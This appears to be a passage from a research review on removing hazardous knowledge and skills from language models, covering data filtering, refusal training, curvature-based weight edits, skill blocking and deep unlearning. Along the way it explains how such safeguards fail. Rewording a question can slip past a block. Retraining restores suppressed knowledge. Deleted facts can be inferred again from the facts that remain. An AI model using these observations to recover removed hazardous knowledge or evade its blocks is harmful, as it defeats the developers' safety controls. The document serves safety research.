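Filtering works better for some kinds of text than others. Maini and colleagues found that models pretrained without toxic text and then trained to behave safely were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models whose pretraining included it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist further training.

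They propose that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to remove. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Toxicity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact, because it can assemble an insult from ordinary words. Seeing toxic text in training may also help the model recognise what to avoid.

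In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found a similar difference when they tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxicity after pretraining. The objective they used for dangerous knowledge, a variant of RMU, reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent. They then trained simple classifiers to find the direction in activation space that marked toxic text, and this direction changed considerably from layer to layer. An objective that suppressed these directions in nine layers reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent.

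This supports treating knowledge and disposition separately, but it doesn't test the claim about filtering. Atil and colleagues' results for dangerous knowledge were also uneven. Their method had the best score on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability for three of four models, but scored zero on Llama 3.1 8B.

O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis leaves out skills, which are neither precise facts nor tendencies. If a model learns a skill such as diagnosing a failed experiment from many harmless documents, a filter aimed at a small hazardous set would leave most of those documents in the training data. None of these filtering experiments tests such a skill.

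### Does a model need to know what it refuses?

A developer might want a model to refuse dangerous questions as well as lack the knowledge to answer them. Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens made refusal easier to train, though they had expected filtering to make it harder. After the same training to refuse medical questions, models with medical words removed refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models with medical documents removed had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests.

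Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker, so users should get refusals.

On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, this cut the WMDP biology score from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent and the general knowledge score from 79.7 to 74.2. Ordinary refusal training cut the biology score to 1.9 but also lowered general knowledge to 47.9, because the model refused many harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained with markers.

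Lee and colleagues also varied the share of marked training answers that were correct, from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

I think the two findings are compatible.

Rathi and Radford asked their models to refuse a whole subject, which a model can do by detecting unfamiliar words. Their filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because both were missing from the training data. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse some virology questions and answer others, which it can do only if it has learned how they differ.

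The marking method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so it suits only companies that keep their weights private. Its below-chance score of 17.9 per cent suggests that the model refuses to answer, since the knowledge is still there. Wrong answers can also contain hazardous information. In a test without answer options, a model treated with RMU got only 8.4 per cent of the hazardous questions right, but a panel of language models found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of its answers. The figure was 6.9 per cent for the model trained with markers.

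### Who draws the boundary

Someone has to label the text before researchers can remove documents, words or weights, and the labels determine what counts as the field. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to define hazardous biology and used WMDP as their target, so their strongest filter removed any document that shared at least two terms with the papers in WMDP's forget set. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of the O'Brien group's classifier at 44 per cent when it caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

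Rathi and Radford set their boundary by having a language model sort short descriptions of features into medical and non-medical. They wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, but they acknowledge that this method finds text about medicine. A passage on statistics, for example, might help a model interpret a drug trial without containing any medical words.

SGTM and GRAM both delete weights, but they still depend on labels for whole documents. SGTM used Wikipedia's own topic classifier and gave each article a single topic. GRAM took its categories mostly from the archives and subject headings under which papers appeared. Through absorption, the removable weights also take in knowledge from similar text that nobody labelled. This helps when the labels are incomplete but makes it harder to say exactly what the weights contain.

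Switching off a virology module built this way would remove knowledge of vaccines along with knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, because papers on both carry the same label. Finer labels would help, but they need a definition of hazard as well as a topic. Lee and colleagues scored individual sentences in WMDP's biology forget set by how closely they resembled text about manipulating organisms rather than clinical text. At their chosen threshold, only 40.5 per cent of the collection counted as hazardous.

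## Separating recall from reasoning in a model's weights

Data filters sort text by subject, so they are poorly suited to removing a skill that a model can learn from text on many subjects. If the unit is a skill, it might be better to look inside the trained model, provided that reasoning and recall rely on different weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire reported a partial division of this kind in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). After they deleted part of a model's weights, the model could recite very little of the text it had memorised but did about as well as before on most tests of logic. It also became much worse at arithmetic, which most people would call a skill.

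### Steep and flat directions

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. After training has lowered the loss, most changes to the weights raise it again, and curvature describes how quickly. If the weights move a small distance *t* in some direction, the loss rises by about ½*ct*², where *c* is the curvature in that direction.

Reciting a passage word for word depends on precise weight values, so a small change to the relevant weights can ruin it. The loss on a memorised passage therefore tends to curve sharply in the weight directions the model uses to recall it.

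Merullo and colleagues averaged curvature over many texts, which makes the directions used for memorisation look flat. Suppose a model has memorised one of its 1,000 training texts, using a direction with a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the others. The average curvature in that direction is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. The first direction is 100 times as curved as the second for the memorised text, but only a tenth as curved on average. Removing memorised text therefore means deleting the directions with low average curvature, which should do little harm to the model's handling of ordinary text.

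To find them, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at the output, then found the main directions of each. Call the input directions *v*ⱼ, with strengths *μ*ⱼ, and the output directions *u*ᵢ, with strengths *λ*ᵢ. Each pair gives a rank-one matrix, the same kind that ROME adds when it edits a fact, and *W* is a weighted sum of them:

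*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ.

The average curvature of each piece is roughly *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature, which together made up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data is public. The calculation doesn't require a list of what the model has memorised, but they used memorised passages to choose the layers.

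### What the model lost

The table gives percentage scores before and after the edit. For recited text, the score is the share of passages that the model continued exactly.

| Kind of task | Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited text | Passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Recited text | Historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Closed-book facts | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
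| Closed-book facts | PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Open-book facts | TriviaQA with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| Open-book facts | OpenBookQA with a relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101 |
| Logic | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| Logic | Deducing the order of seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93 |

The edited model lost 13 points on the version of TriviaQA where it had to remember the answers, but only 4 on the version where it could read them in an article. Models trained on filtered data showed a similar ability to use supplied information.

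The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A rival method that switches off individual weights raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but lowered scores only to 76.6 on TriviaQA and 61.0 on GSM8K. So general damage to the model does not fully explain the losses in facts and arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues found that recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but the score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. Facts that appear often enough in training may be stored in the same widely used directions as grammar.

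The gain in logic from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent deserves some caution, because it amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 250. In the paper's printed example, the edited model makes the same mistake as the original in evaluating "False or not (True)", then groups the rest of the expression wrongly and happens to reach the right answer.

### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model used the right method and worked out the 80 and 160 correctly, in exactly the same words as the original model, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

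Other results fit this example. Accuracy on multi-step problems in pure arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, and accuracy on counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. Accuracy on a university-level computer science exam, which might seem to need similar abilities, hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may have a real procedure for adding that needs precise weights other tasks rarely use. Their method can't distinguish the two, because either could give the weights low average curvature.

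This makes it hard to separate knowledge cleanly from skill. Addition is ordinarily considered a skill, since a model can add numbers it has never seen together, yet GSM8K scores fell further than scores on either set of trivia questions. The edit seems to separate widely used weights from narrowly used ones. Facts often rely on narrowly used weights and logic on widely used ones, but a skill can also rely on narrowly used weights.

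### Checks in smaller models

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea in networks small enough to calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the most curved directions gave nearly full accuracy on ordinary pictures but less than 30 per cent on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so they could not separate the two.

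When the researchers instead mislabelled a tenth of the ordinary pictures, the result also depended on which pictures they used to measure curvature. In one late layer, the wrong labels separated well from the right ones when they left the mislabelled pictures out of the calculation, and less well when they included them. A developer who wants a clean split may therefore need to know in advance which data the model has memorised.

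Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, until they had memorised a fixed set of regression problems. Removing flat directions from one feed-forward layer made these models worse at the memorised problems but better at new ones. This supports the idea that memorised material can interfere with a more general method.

Bernstein and colleagues stress that the technique can't target chosen items, so it is not unlearning. It also may not show which items a model has memorised. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in image generators, curvature was a good sign of how much a whole model had memorised but a poor predictor of whether it had memorised any single image.

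### Which documents teach a method?

In an earlier experiment, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared recall and reasoning by tracing which training documents had most affected a model's answers. Their paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model was given 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

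Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect. For a document *x*,

influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*),

where *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, *L*(*x*) is its loss on the document, and ∇ marks how each changes with the weights. *H* is the matrix of curvatures, and dividing by it makes flat directions count for more, since training can move the weights further along them. Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents this way for every question.

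The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. They contained the answer to a mathematical question twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Parts of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents but had little influence.

Documents that ranked highly for the mathematical questions often demonstrated the method. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. Documents giving the formula, or code that applied it, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while the models mostly relied on different documents for different factual questions.

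Each document mattered less, on average, for reasoning than for facts. Yet in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, so the results don't fit a simple split in which facts come from a few documents and reasoning from many. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they warn that the finding could be noise. The clearer difference between reasoning and facts is that the same documents help with many reasoning questions of one mathematical type.

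The 5 million documents are also only a sample of the training data, so the most influential documents may be missing from it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the documents they found were so relevant.

Two-step arithmetic was one of their three types of problem, but their results don't necessarily contradict the suggestion that models memorise sums. They measured influence on the whole worked solution, which is mostly method. In the sheep problem, the edit left the method intact but broke a single sum. Both experiments could be right if models learn how to set out a calculation from many demonstrations and store the arithmetic itself more narrowly.

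*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) has since tested the effect of procedures directly by pretraining models on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Certain kinds of sequence improved specific reasoning abilities. A filter that removes text about a hazardous subject would leave these sequences in the training data.

### Switching off mathematics, coding and languages

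Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove whole skills. They defined each skill by a set of examples, using GSM8K for mathematics, the MBPP programming exercises for Python, and reading comprehension questions for each of seven languages.

Their more successful method, Key Space Detection, uses the list of numbers inside a feed-forward layer that ROME treats as a key. The researchers run the model on examples of the skill and calculate the average *m*ᵢ and standard deviation *s*ᵢ of each number in the key. Then they draw a box around the averages. A new key *k* lies inside the box if

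*m*ᵢ − *αs*ᵢ < *k*ᵢ < *m*ᵢ + *αs*ᵢ for every *i*,

where *α* sets the size of the box. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with *α* between 15 and 20 contained essentially all of the mathematics questions and none of the coding ones. Whenever a key falls inside the box, the system stops the answer and replies that the query is not valid.

Li, Sun and Weng blocked mathematics and Python together in Llama 3 70B. The model's score fell from 47.5 to 8.1 per cent on GSM8K (mathematics) and from 61.1 to 0.5 per cent on MBPP (Python), but only from 64.9 to 64.8 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

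The method causes very large losses on the targets and almost none elsewhere, but it leaves every weight unchanged. It is closer to a refusal than to unlearning, and anyone with the weights could run the model without it. The MMLU score is also suspiciously high. Several MMLU subjects are mathematical, so losing mathematics would probably have lowered the score by a point or more. The box may be responding more to the form of a GSM8K problem than to the need for mathematics.

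Methods that interfere with the network's calculations did more damage to other skills. Neuron Adjust, the researchers' other method, shifts the activity of individual units away from levels typical of the unwanted skill. It could suppress English, Spanish or Hindi with fairly little effect on other languages, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially lowered the score in at least one other language. An older method, which deletes units, did even more damage. When the researchers used it to remove coding and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01 per cent of its units. The two skills probably share some units.

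### Is a set of tasks enough to define a skill?

Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that their approach can remove only what a dataset captures. A skill applies to new instances, so any set of examples covers only part of it, just as the WMDP exam covers only part of a hazardous field.

A lower GSM8K score doesn't show why a model failed. Merullo and colleagues' edit lowered the score by causing arithmetic errors, and Key Space Detection lowered it by blocking replies. A model could also fail because it misread the problem or chose the wrong operation. A calculator might restore most of the ability lost to Merullo and colleagues' edit, while rewording the question might be enough to get past Key Space Detection's block.

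A tester could find out which ability a model had lost by marking its working separately from its answer, giving it a calculator, and rewriting the problems in unfamiliar forms. This takes more effort than running a benchmark, but a lower benchmark score alone shows only that the model did worse on those tasks.

### Do skills come in countable pieces?

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's abilities come in separate pieces, each either present or absent, which would make a regulator's job easier. The paper calls each piece a quantum and defines it as an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. On this view, facts and skills are the same kind of unit.

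The hypothesis has three parts. Predicting text requires a set of quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful ones first. And usefulness follows a power law, so that the *k*th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1). A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still lacks the rest, and adding up their shares gives

(loss after *n* quanta) − (lowest possible loss) ∝ *n*^−*α*.

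This would explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows even if it gains each ability suddenly. Michaud and colleagues measured *α* at about 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss.

In an artificial test with 500 small tasks, networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was, while average performance improved smoothly, as predicted. The researchers then looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 of its correct predictions according to which weights would have to change to improve them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off at roughly the expected rate, with an exponent of −1.24 against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty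 was at least 0.2.

The evidence from natural language is weaker than this suggests. For most words, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. This could mean that most predictions need many quanta, or that there are no quanta and learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps that assumption but reports that the original model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

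The 2023 model also treats quanta as independent, but later experiments suggest that many skills depend on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on an artificial task that combined four simpler ones. When the networks also trained on the simpler tasks, 27 of 40 learned the combined task, but none of 40 learned it when trained on that task alone, even after 2 billion examples.

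They then tried to keep one combined skill and delete another by removing the units that mattered least to the first. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little further training could often restore some of the second. How much returned varied a lot between networks. In a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, they tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code. After some retraining, removing units at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. So even if quanta exist, they need not occupy separate parts of a network that an engineer can cut out.

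The most recent support comes from *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026). They trained a small transformer to write numbers as English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", and tracked what it learned over time. From this they extracted 13 candidate quanta and built a simpler model around them, which agreed with the original on 84.7 per cent of predictions. The units linked to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, were only weakly active, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. But naming numbers follows a short set of known rules, and they have not tested their method on natural language. They also accept that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

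### From arithmetic to hazardous skills

None of these experiments tested a hazardous skill. The closest evidence comes from the science subjects in a harder version of MMLU, which Merullo and colleagues ran before and after their edit. The model's score fell from 47.8 to 45.3 per cent in biology, from 34.5 to 30.1 in health and from 16.3 to 12.0 in chemistry. An edit that nearly eliminates recitation can therefore leave a model with most of its score in the broader subject that includes a hazardous field.

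Bernstein and colleagues think their work supports the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which can reason but lack particular information. Such a model would be safer if a user needed it to supply an obscure detail. It would offer less protection against someone who already has the documents and wants help understanding them, because Merullo and colleagues' edited model lost little of its ability to answer from supplied text.

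The edit's effect on a skill such as troubleshooting is hard to predict. Working out why a soufflé collapsed takes some general reasoning, some facts about eggs and perhaps a small calculation. The edit would probably spare the reasoning, damage the rarer facts and make the calculation unreliable. Diagnosing a failed laboratory experiment presumably involves a similar mixture, in unknown proportions, so a developer would have to test the edited model on unfamiliar failures. Those tests would measure only the model's skill, and a person at the bench also needs manual skill.

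A developer might be able to prevent a model from learning a hazardous skill by withholding the simpler skills it depends on, as in the experiment where no network learned the combined task alone. But troubleshooting depends on skills such as arithmetic, careful reading and comparing explanations, and a model without those would be of little use.

Blocking a hazardous skill with a method like Key Space Detection is more practical for a company that keeps its weights private. The company would need a collection of hazardous requests to define the box, and requests in an unfamiliar form would probably fall outside it.

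## Harmless facts that imply a removed one

Merullo and colleagues' edit preserved most of a model's ability to reason logically. That is useful in a general assistant, but it makes facts harder to delete, because a model that can still reason may work out a deleted fact from the ones it has left. A developer therefore has to consider what the remaining facts imply in combination and can't treat each fact separately.

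A 2026 LessWrong post, *critique of machine unlearning*, gives the simplest form of the argument. Suppose a model has learned A, B and C, where A and B together imply C, and a developer removes C. If the model retains A and B and can still draw inferences, it can derive C again by reasoning through a question step by step.

Even if A, B and C were stored in completely separate weights, C would still follow from A and B. This problem therefore differs from entanglement, which limits removable modules such as GRAM's.

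### Three ways to respond

The first of three responses the post considers is for the developer to remove A or B along with C. This works, but A and B may both be harmless and useful, and other conclusions the model should keep probably depend on them.

Removing the model's ability to draw inferences would also block C, but it would ruin the model for almost any purpose.

Or the developer could try to train the model to reason normally except when A and B would lead it to C. According to the post, this probably wouldn't work, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions and such an exception is not simple. Training would probably either hide C so superficially that a little more training restores it, or damage inference in general. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, although the quick recovery of knowledge after RMU is consistent with the first outcome. A company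 that keeps its weights private could instead leave the model unchanged and block any answer that contains C, but the model would still have C, and the filter would have to recognise C however it is worded.

Most research on the problem therefore asks which premises to remove.

### A family example

Suppose a model must not know that Ann is Carl's grandmother. It also knows four other facts:

1. Ann is Beth's mother.
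2. Beth is Carl's mother.
3. Dan is Beth's full brother.
4. Ann is Dan's mother.

Facts 1 and 2 imply the forbidden conclusion. Facts 3 and 4 imply fact 1, because full siblings have the same mother, so facts 2, 3 and 4 also imply the conclusion.

| Removed along with the conclusion | Blocks the inference? | Total facts removed | What the model can no longer tell anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 1 | Nothing, since it can derive the conclusion again |
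| Fact 1 | No | 2 | Nothing, since facts 3 and 4 restore fact 1 |
| Fact 2 | Yes | 2 | Who Carl's mother is |
| Facts 1 and 3 | Yes | 3 | Who Beth's mother is, and that Beth has a brother |
| Facts 1 and 4 | Yes | 3 | Who Beth's and Dan's mother is |
| All four | Yes | 5 | Anything about the family |

Removing fact 2 requires the fewest deletions, because both routes use it. But it may not be the least harmful choice in practice. For example, a school that needs to telephone Carl's mother would much rather lose the two facts about Ann's children.

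The table also assumes that the developer knows every fact the model has learned about the family. If the model had also learned that Dan is the full brother of one of Carl's parents, it could infer from this and fact 4 that Ann is Carl's grandmother, even without fact 2.

These removals all leave in place the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. That rule is also a premise, but the model needs it to reason about every other family.

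### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) turned this problem into a test in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A developer who removes facts from a model has achieved deep unlearning if nobody can deduce the target fact from those that remain by applying a fixed list of logical rules any number of times. The set of removed facts is minimal if restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. The family has three minimal sets: the conclusion and fact 2; the conclusion and facts 1 and 3; and the conclusion and facts 1 and 4.

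The test produces two scores:

recall = (facts in a minimal set that the model has forgotten) ÷ (all facts in that set), using whichever minimal set gives the highest result

accuracy = (facts outside that set that the model still gets right) ÷ (all facts outside that set)

A model that has forgotten only the conclusion and fact 1 has a recall of 2/3, but the conclusion can still be deduced through Dan. The conclusion can be deduced whenever exact recall is below 1, because a removal that blocked every route would include all of some minimal set. The researchers' passing mark of 0.8 was therefore generous.

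Wu, Yadav and colleagues invented a network of families, with plausible birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and fine-tuned four models on it. They then tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. The best result came from Llama 2 7B with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target less likely. When recall reached 0.8, accuracy had fallen to 0.77, so removing one fact also removed nearly a quarter of the others.

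The same method could remove the target alone with little damage. The extra damage was mostly to other family relationships, where accuracy dropped to about 0.6 in the two Llama models, compared with over 0.8 for birthplaces, jobs and birth years.

Family relationships are an extreme case because they follow strict rules and almost every one can be deduced in several ways. Deep unlearning of a single fact could therefore require removing more than ten facts. The models tested were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the two larger models did better than the two smaller ones.

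### Facts that only make an answer likely

Most inferences are less certain than those about grandmothers. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Craters have other causes, so these facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but most people would infer that it is.

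Wei and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the remaining facts support the target. For each of 200 targets per model, they took related facts from YAGO3-10, a public database, and asked the model whether each was true, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where the *p*ᵢ are the probabilities of the three options, adjusted to match how often the model is right. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two options. A fact counted as known if the model chose "yes" with an entropy of no more than 1 bit.

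They collected chains of up to three known facts leading from the target's subject to its object. Another language model, o4-mini, judged from these facts alone how confidently someone could infer the target, on a scale from 0 to 5. The effectiveness of unlearning was then

(score before − score after) ÷ (score before).

They tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In most cases, a method looked at least 20 per cent less effective when the judge was given the related facts than when it was given only the target, and in over half the cases the drop exceeded 30 per cent. For example, the effectiveness of one method on Qwen fell from 0.389 to 0.244.

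One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Afterwards, the model's entropy on this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so it no longer counted as known. But the model still connected the firm with a company called Brookfield Office Properties, and retained the fact that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the removed fact from these two.

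That is only a good guess, since a property company may own buildings by many architects. Whether it is a problem depends on how easily someone can check it, and anyone can look up who designed an office tower.

A few methods seemed to hold up well against related facts, but they did so by damaging the model's knowledge of nearby facts in general. One method's effectiveness on Qwen fell only from 0.963 to 0.941, but it also changed the model's answers to 39 per cent of questions about nearby facts that had no bearing on the target.

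The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. Some disagreements arose because the students missed routes to the target in sets of 50 to 100 facts, and others because the judge missed an inference with several steps. The judge did the reasoning, not the unlearned model, so the experiment shows what a capable reader could learn from the facts a model has kept. That is the relevant question if the reader is a person with bad intentions, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would make the connection itself.

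A removed fact can also be inferred from its consequences. If Carl's birthday card to Ann begins "Dear Grandma", a reader can tell that Ann is his grandmother even if that fact has been removed. *UIPE* (2025) pairs facts about 12 invented people with other facts that follow from them, to test whether a model can work out the facts it has forgotten from those it still knows. It proposes removing the related knowledge as well.

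### The cheapest cut

If removing the target alone does too little and removing every supporting fact does too much, one compromise is to remove just enough facts to break each route to the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a minimum-cut problem, a standard problem in graph theory. In a graph like LUCID's, where facts link entities, a cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the target's subject to its object. A minimum cut is one whose links have the lowest total weight.

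The method sets the penalty for removing a fact equal to the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Beth is Carl's mother, 0.4 that Ann is Beth's mother, 0.3 that Ann is Dan's mother and 0.95 that Dan is Beth's brother. Removing the fact that Beth is Carl's mother has a penalty of 0.9, while removing both facts about Ann's children has a penalty of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the method would remove the two facts about Ann. This is sensible if confidence is a fair guide to usefulness, but a model can have more confidence in trivia than in something important.

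Finding the links is the harder part. Wang and colleagues start from the target's subject, ask the model for related facts, and repeat this with each new name. They also decode the model's middle layers to find names missing from its answer. A separate language model then discards any path whose facts don't support the target. The search took about 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5 27B and 158 seconds on Gemma 4 31B.

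They tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter books. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. For each path, they compared the model's confidence in the weakest fact before and after unlearning, and counted the path as broken if the model got any fact in it wrong. An average score of 1 means every path was broken. The table shows the results for an unlearning method that also trains on a retain set.

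| Model | Removed | Number of facts removed | Paths weakened or broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 84.4% |
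| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 19.6% |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the effect of removing everything and did far less damage, but this result comes from the most favourable of the five unlearning methods. With the other four, the cut left only 74.5 to 78.1 per cent of Qwen's nearby answers unchanged. On Gemma, the cut broke far fewer paths than full removal did, but full removal was hardly practical because two of the methods reduced Gemma's score on a reasoning benchmark to zero.

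Part of the improvement came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples, the score on Qwen rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to the 0.883 reached with the cut.

The cut also depends on how many of the paths the search finds. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as the researchers found in a reference graph built from the books themselves. Removal also worked less well as the number of target facts grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. A list of hazardous facts might contain far more than 200.

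### Do models put facts together?

These scores measure whether facts that imply the removed one remain in the model, but not whether the model combines them to infer it. The evidence that models do this on their own is mixed, and results depend largely on whether they can write out their reasoning.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that had been censored from its training data but that other documents still hinted at, and found a case where it could. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five mystery cities with names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the mystery city, so no single distance revealed much about its location.

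One of the mystery cities, City 50337, was Paris. The models named the cities correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food was common in one of the cities, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent.

Treutlein and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence appears in training but not in the prompt. In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could often write down the function that connected them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, using facts from earlier training to explain later examples.

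The ability was unreliable. Models failed to learn some of the functions, and when they had to apply two functions in turn, they did only 6 percentage points better than the baseline. The training data was also unusually helpful, with about 5,000 examples per city and nothing unrelated mixed in. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, because those would need much more complex inferences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so this conclusion may not hold for later models.

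Two-step, or two-hop, recall means answering a question by combining two known facts. In 2025, Anthropic traced an example inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how the model first activated a representation of Texas, then combined it with one for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers checked traces like this by changing the activations. In another example, replacing the activations for "antonym" with those for "synonym" made the model answer "little" instead of "large" when asked for the opposite of "small".

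A model can combine two familiar facts without writing out the steps, but it often can't do this with unfamiliar facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment in which four models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts one at a time. The models recalled each fact perfectly, and they did well on questions that required two of them when they could write out the steps first. Otherwise, they did no better than chance. ROME's near-zero scores on the two-step questions in RippleEdits fit this pattern.

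Training larger models has helped surprisingly little. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* reported a test in which a model had to follow a link from one person to another and then give the second person's birth year. With three people to choose from, guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Only models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

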